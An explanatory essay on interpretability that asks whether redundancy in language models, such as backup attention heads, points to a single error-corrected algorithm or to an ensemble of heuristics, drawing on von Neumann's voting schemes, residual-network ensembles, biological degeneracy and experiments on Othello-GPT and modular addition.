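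The results differ only when the errors are related:

| Three voters, each wrong on 10% of inputs | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Copies of one procedure, independent errors | 2.8% |
| Different rules, independent errors | 2.8% |
| Copies with one shared flaw that causes every error | 10% |
| Copies with a shared flaw on 4% of inputs, other errors independent | 5.1% |
| Different rules that never fail on the same input | 0% |

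Voting can't correct a shared flaw, however many copies vote. In the fourth row, even a thousand copies would be wrong on 4 per cent of inputs. Three rules with different blind spots can do better than independent copies, because on any input two of the three are right.

The same scheme works for small parts of a machine. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who analysed it for computers in 1962, note that each of the three modules might be a whole computer, an adder or a single gate. A designer could therefore triplicate only one step of an algorithm. The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups resemble this arrangement.

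The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, the total error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the vote itself fails 1 per cent of the time (ε = 0.01), the error rate in the example rises from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent. Von Neumann showed that if ε is 1/6 or more, voting can never improve on machines that are right more than half the time. A system can therefore have many redundant parts and still depend on the one part that combines their results, much as many attention heads can write to a single refusal direction.

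His more elaborate scheme looks more like a neural network. It replaces every wire with a bundle of wires, and the bundle signals "yes" if nearly all its wires are active. At intervals, the machine shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 20 per cent of the wires are wrong, one round of voting reduces this to about 10 per cent, a second to 3 per cent and a third to 0.3 per cent, provided the voting components themselves don't fail. No single wire is necessary, because many different subsets could carry the signal, but the machine as a whole can still run one algorithm.

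Unlike the components of these machines, a language model's components don't normally fail at random while it processes a prompt, so "noise" has to mean that each copy learned the procedure slightly wrongly and is inaccurate on particular inputs. Such errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume a constant chance of failure, since a real component's reliability may depend on its inputs and its history. The percentages in the table therefore can't be applied directly to a model, but the counterexample doesn't depend on them, because it only has to show that a single procedure can survive the loss of parts.

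### Would training produce error correction?

Nobody designs the spare heads in a language model, but Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, gives a reason why learning might favour them. People often assume that learning prefers simple solutions, meaning those with a short description. Murfet argues that in Bayesian learning, which gives each possible solution a probability in light of the data, "simple" also includes being robust to errors.

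His example is a computer program that has a small probability h of misreading a certain symbol each time it reads it. If a single misreading can change the output, the extra loss typically grows in proportion to h². If the program always recovers from one misreading, the loss grows no faster than h³. If the learner tolerates an extra loss of one in a million, then, ignoring constant factors, h can be as large as 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The error-corrected program therefore has more neighbours that work almost as well.

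Bayesian learning favours solutions with many such neighbours. In the theory Murfet uses, each parameter adds to a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient. An ordinary symbol adds 1/2, while one protected against a single misreading adds at most 1/3. So the learner should prefer a program that corrects its errors to one of equal length that fits the data equally well but doesn't correct them.

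A program can get this protection by running several times and taking a majority vote. This redundancy uses only one copy of the code, so it requires neither a second set of parts nor a second method.

The relation between Bayesian learning and neural network training is poorly understood, and Murfet says it isn't known whether training favours this kind of error correction. He suggests backup heads as a possible example, but they are weak evidence by themselves because iterative inference could also produce them.

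It is also unclear what errors a network would need to correct. A reader commenting on the post suggests that they come from interference, because a network that runs many computations in the same neurons has to keep repairing the data those computations share. The reader imagines many short error-correcting programs running at once, which would make the network both an ensemble and error-corrected.

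If single algorithms often become redundant during training, finding redundancy is only weak evidence for an ensemble of heuristics over a single algorithm. The evidence gets weaker as the rates of redundancy in ensembles and single algorithms get closer. With hypothetical rates of 90 per cent for ensembles and 60 per cent for single algorithms, finding redundancy should raise the probability of an ensemble from 50 to 60 per cent.

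### Residual networks as ensembles

The best-known case for the ensemble view comes from image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks built from blocks that each add to a residual stream. With two blocks, f and g, an input y becomes

y + f(y) + g(y + f(y))

In a network with a residual stream, information can pass through each block or skip it, so two blocks give four paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting a block removes only half of these paths. Without a residual stream, there is only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

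The experiments supported this account. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without a residual stream reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that change the resolution of the image. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted or reordered more blocks. They take this gradual rise as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour, though they say the networks are not strict ensembles.

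Deleting ten blocks left about one path in a thousand and raised the error from about 6 per cent to around 20 per cent. Veit and colleagues explain that the damage wasn't worse because deletion mostly removes long paths, while short ones matter most in training. Paths through 5 to 17 blocks supplied almost all of the training signal, although they make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. By their formula, 34 per cent of the 5-block paths survive the loss of ten blocks, but only 1.5 per cent of the 17-block paths do.

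*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers further support for the ensemble view. It tested a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block, which had an error of 6.42 per cent, almost the same as the 6.37 per cent of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. A wide, shallow network can therefore learn the task about as well, but this doesn't show that a trained deep network works like a collection of shallow ones. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to express the ensemble view in more exact mathematics.

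In the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2016), one reviewer objected that the members of an ordinary ensemble are trained separately, whereas these paths share weights. Each block lies on half of all the paths, so a flaw in one block affects half the supposed voters. Von Neumann's calculation requires independent voters, and these paths are far from independent.

Another reviewer noted that the separation into paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. If f doubles its input and g triples it, the output is 12y, which is the sum of four paths (y + 2y + 3y + 6y). But if g squares its input instead, it receives y + 2y and returns 9y², while squaring the two contributions separately gives y² + 4y² = 5y². The other 4y² comes from multiplying the two contributions together, so it can't be assigned to either path alone.

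A third reviewer offered a simpler explanation for the results, which is that losing one block changes little because each block's output is small compared with the sum. The same reviewer warned that the ensemble might be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way, and the experiments don't rule this out.

A single algorithm can also pass the deletion and shuffling tests. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 repeats one step:

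x ← x + ½(2/x − x)

Each step of Newton's method for the square root of 2 adds a correction to a running value, just as a residual block does. Starting from 1, five steps give the root to more than 20 decimal places. Deleting any one step still leaves 11 correct decimal places. Deleting two gives 1.414216, deleting three gives 1.4167, and deleting four gives 1.5. Shuffling the steps makes no difference because they are identical. The example shows that a gradual decline after deletions is not enough to identify an ensemble. It doesn't show that image classifiers work like Newton's method, because the blocks of a trained network aren't identical.

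### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a better case for the ensemble view because they start from a review of the mechanisms researchers have identified rather than from robustness. They conclude that a model's output is like the verdict of "a gigantic committee" whose members work mostly in isolation and range widely in quality, from memorised text and shallow associations to general principles.

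Some of the best evidence that a model uses different procedures comes from conflicts between them. Researchers found a circuit that processes the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations". A mechanism that responded only to logical form would treat plausible and implausible arguments alike, so something that responds to content must also influence the answer. This is stronger evidence than a successful backup would be, because the two mechanisms favour different answers.

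Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment that sorted a model's weights by the curvature of the loss, averaged over many inputs. Removing the low-curvature weights suppressed recitation of memorised text and recall of facts, but had little effect on logical reasoning or on answering questions whose answers were in the prompt. This suggests that a model stores general and specialised abilities partly in different weights. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model has several methods for one task, since recitation and reasoning are different tasks.

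Another of the paper's examples fits less well. A small network trained on modular addition combines the results of circles with five different frequencies, and the paper presents this as a glimpse of the committee. Earlier, the paper uses the same network as its main example of a model that has discovered a general principle. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the five circles all do the same kind of calculation, so they show that a model can work in parallel but not that it mixes different methods.

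In Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model can contain a general procedure alongside shortcuts that sometimes override it. A model could therefore use a single algorithm for one task and a loose collection of rules for another, or change methods within a task.

### Twin engines, or sails and oars

Biologists have separate words for two things that interpretability researchers often call redundancy. In biology, redundancy usually means that the same structure is repeated, while degeneracy means that different structures can perform the same function. (This is not the parameter degeneracy discussed in connection with pruning.) *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, uses a boat with two engines as an example of redundancy and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy.

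A boat with two engines and a boat with an engine and sails fail in different circumstances. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines on the first, but a lack of wind stops only the sails on the second. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, defines degenerate parts as those that are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. For example, cells can process glucose through two chemical pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway. Either can substitute for the other, although their overall effects differ. Heuristics that overlap on some inputs would be degenerate in this sense, while copies of one procedure would be redundant.

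Partial overlap can also make a system robust when no part has an exact substitute. Whitacre describes agents that can each do two tasks. For example, one agent can do tasks 1 and 2, and another can do tasks 2 and 3. If task 3 needs more help, the second agent can move to it while the first covers task 2. Spare capacity for task 1 then helps with task 3, though neither agent can do both. In a neural network, this kind of compensation might appear as modest changes in many components. The compensation from outside the documented backups in GPT-2 small would fit this pattern, though some of it came from opposing components becoming weaker.

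Whether two parts count as the same depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of neurons that produce the same rhythm, although their ion channels and synapses have completely different properties. Someone studying the rhythm could treat the networks as equivalent, even though their mechanisms differ at the level of ion channels. Likewise, two attention heads can have different weights and still both copy the name they attend to. They are degenerate when compared by their weights, but redundant when compared by the step they perform in the name-completion procedure.

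The same problem arises when counting algorithms. Finding the largest of 7, 2 and 5 by comparing from the left gives an intermediate value of 7, while comparing from the right gives 5. These are the same algorithm if the algorithm is "keep the larger of two numbers until one is left", but different algorithms if an algorithm is defined by its intermediate quantities. The same question applies to networks that add using circular number codes, because they can share a general scheme for addition but combine the inputs differently.

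Neither level is correct for every purpose. But researchers need to choose the intermediate quantities before running a test, because almost any set of mechanisms can be described as one algorithm if the description is vague enough.

### Tests that can separate the cases

Suppose two groups of components, A and B, can each produce the right answer. Several tests give different results depending on whether the groups implement the same procedure or different heuristics.

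| Test | Copies of one procedure | Different heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Look for intermediate quantities | The same ones in A and B | Different ones |
| Copy an intermediate value from A to B | B's answer changes to match | The answer doesn't change as predicted |
| Compare errors with A or B removed | Any shared flaw affects the same inputs | Often different inputs |
| Try unusual inputs | A and B tend to succeed or fail together | One can fail where the other works |

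Othello-GPT shows how the search for an intermediate quantity works. This small model was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello and was never given a board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to determine whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

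A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the internal representation of a disc from one colour to the other. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Its later steps therefore use a representation of the board, as a unified algorithm would.

The model may still build that representation from heuristics. Other researchers found a rule in Othello-GPT that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. They also found neurons that track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are more common late in the game, such as those at the edge. A shared quantity is therefore good evidence about the steps that use it, but much weaker evidence about those that produce it. The model also seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves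 of a game, possibly because simpler rules are enough by then. Researchers would miss this change if they tested only the middle of the game.

Interchange interventions are most useful when the rival procedures predict different results. In the search for the largest of 7, 2 and 5, replacing the intermediate value with 1 gives 5 if the procedure started from the left and 7 if it started from the right. Replacing it with 8 gives 8 in both cases, so that replacement doesn't distinguish the two procedures.

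Two procedures that are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs will be wrong together on 1 per cent if their errors are independent, and on the full 10 per cent if one shared flaw causes all the errors. Different procedures can also fail together because some inputs are hard for both, so a high overlap does not prove that they are copies. Suppose each procedure is wrong on 2 per cent of easy inputs and 82 per cent of hard ones, and a tenth of inputs are hard. Each is then wrong on 10 per cent of inputs overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on 6.8 per cent of inputs.

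Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing inputs of similar difficulty and checking whether the wrong answers match. If both groups produce 85 for 36 + 59, a common flaw is more likely than if one produces 85 and the other 98. Failures on different inputs are harder to interpret, since independent noise can cause them even when both groups run the same procedure.

Unusual inputs help because they can expose a limitation built into a rule. When the wrong name comes first, every copy of the first-name heuristic will fail, however little noise it has, but the three-step name-completion procedure will still succeed.

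Success on new inputs doesn't always show that a model uses a unified algorithm, though. Othello-GPT was trained without any games that began with a particular move, a quarter of all possible games, and it still produced legal moves in them. The model therefore can't have only memorised sequences of moves, but it could have used local rules about neighbouring squares, because those would also apply in games it had never seen.

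The test is more decisive when one of the candidates is pure memorisation. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned addition modulo 113. The network first memorised its training problems, then gradually formed a procedure that adds by rotating around circles. For part of training, it contained both. The researchers could measure each mechanism's performance separately by ablating the circular procedure in some runs and everything except that procedure in others. The memorised answers helped only with the training problems, while the circular procedure also worked on new ones.

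The network then lost most of its memorised answers because its training penalised large weights. Accuracy on the training problems had reached 100 per cent long before, so that score did not show that one method was replacing another.
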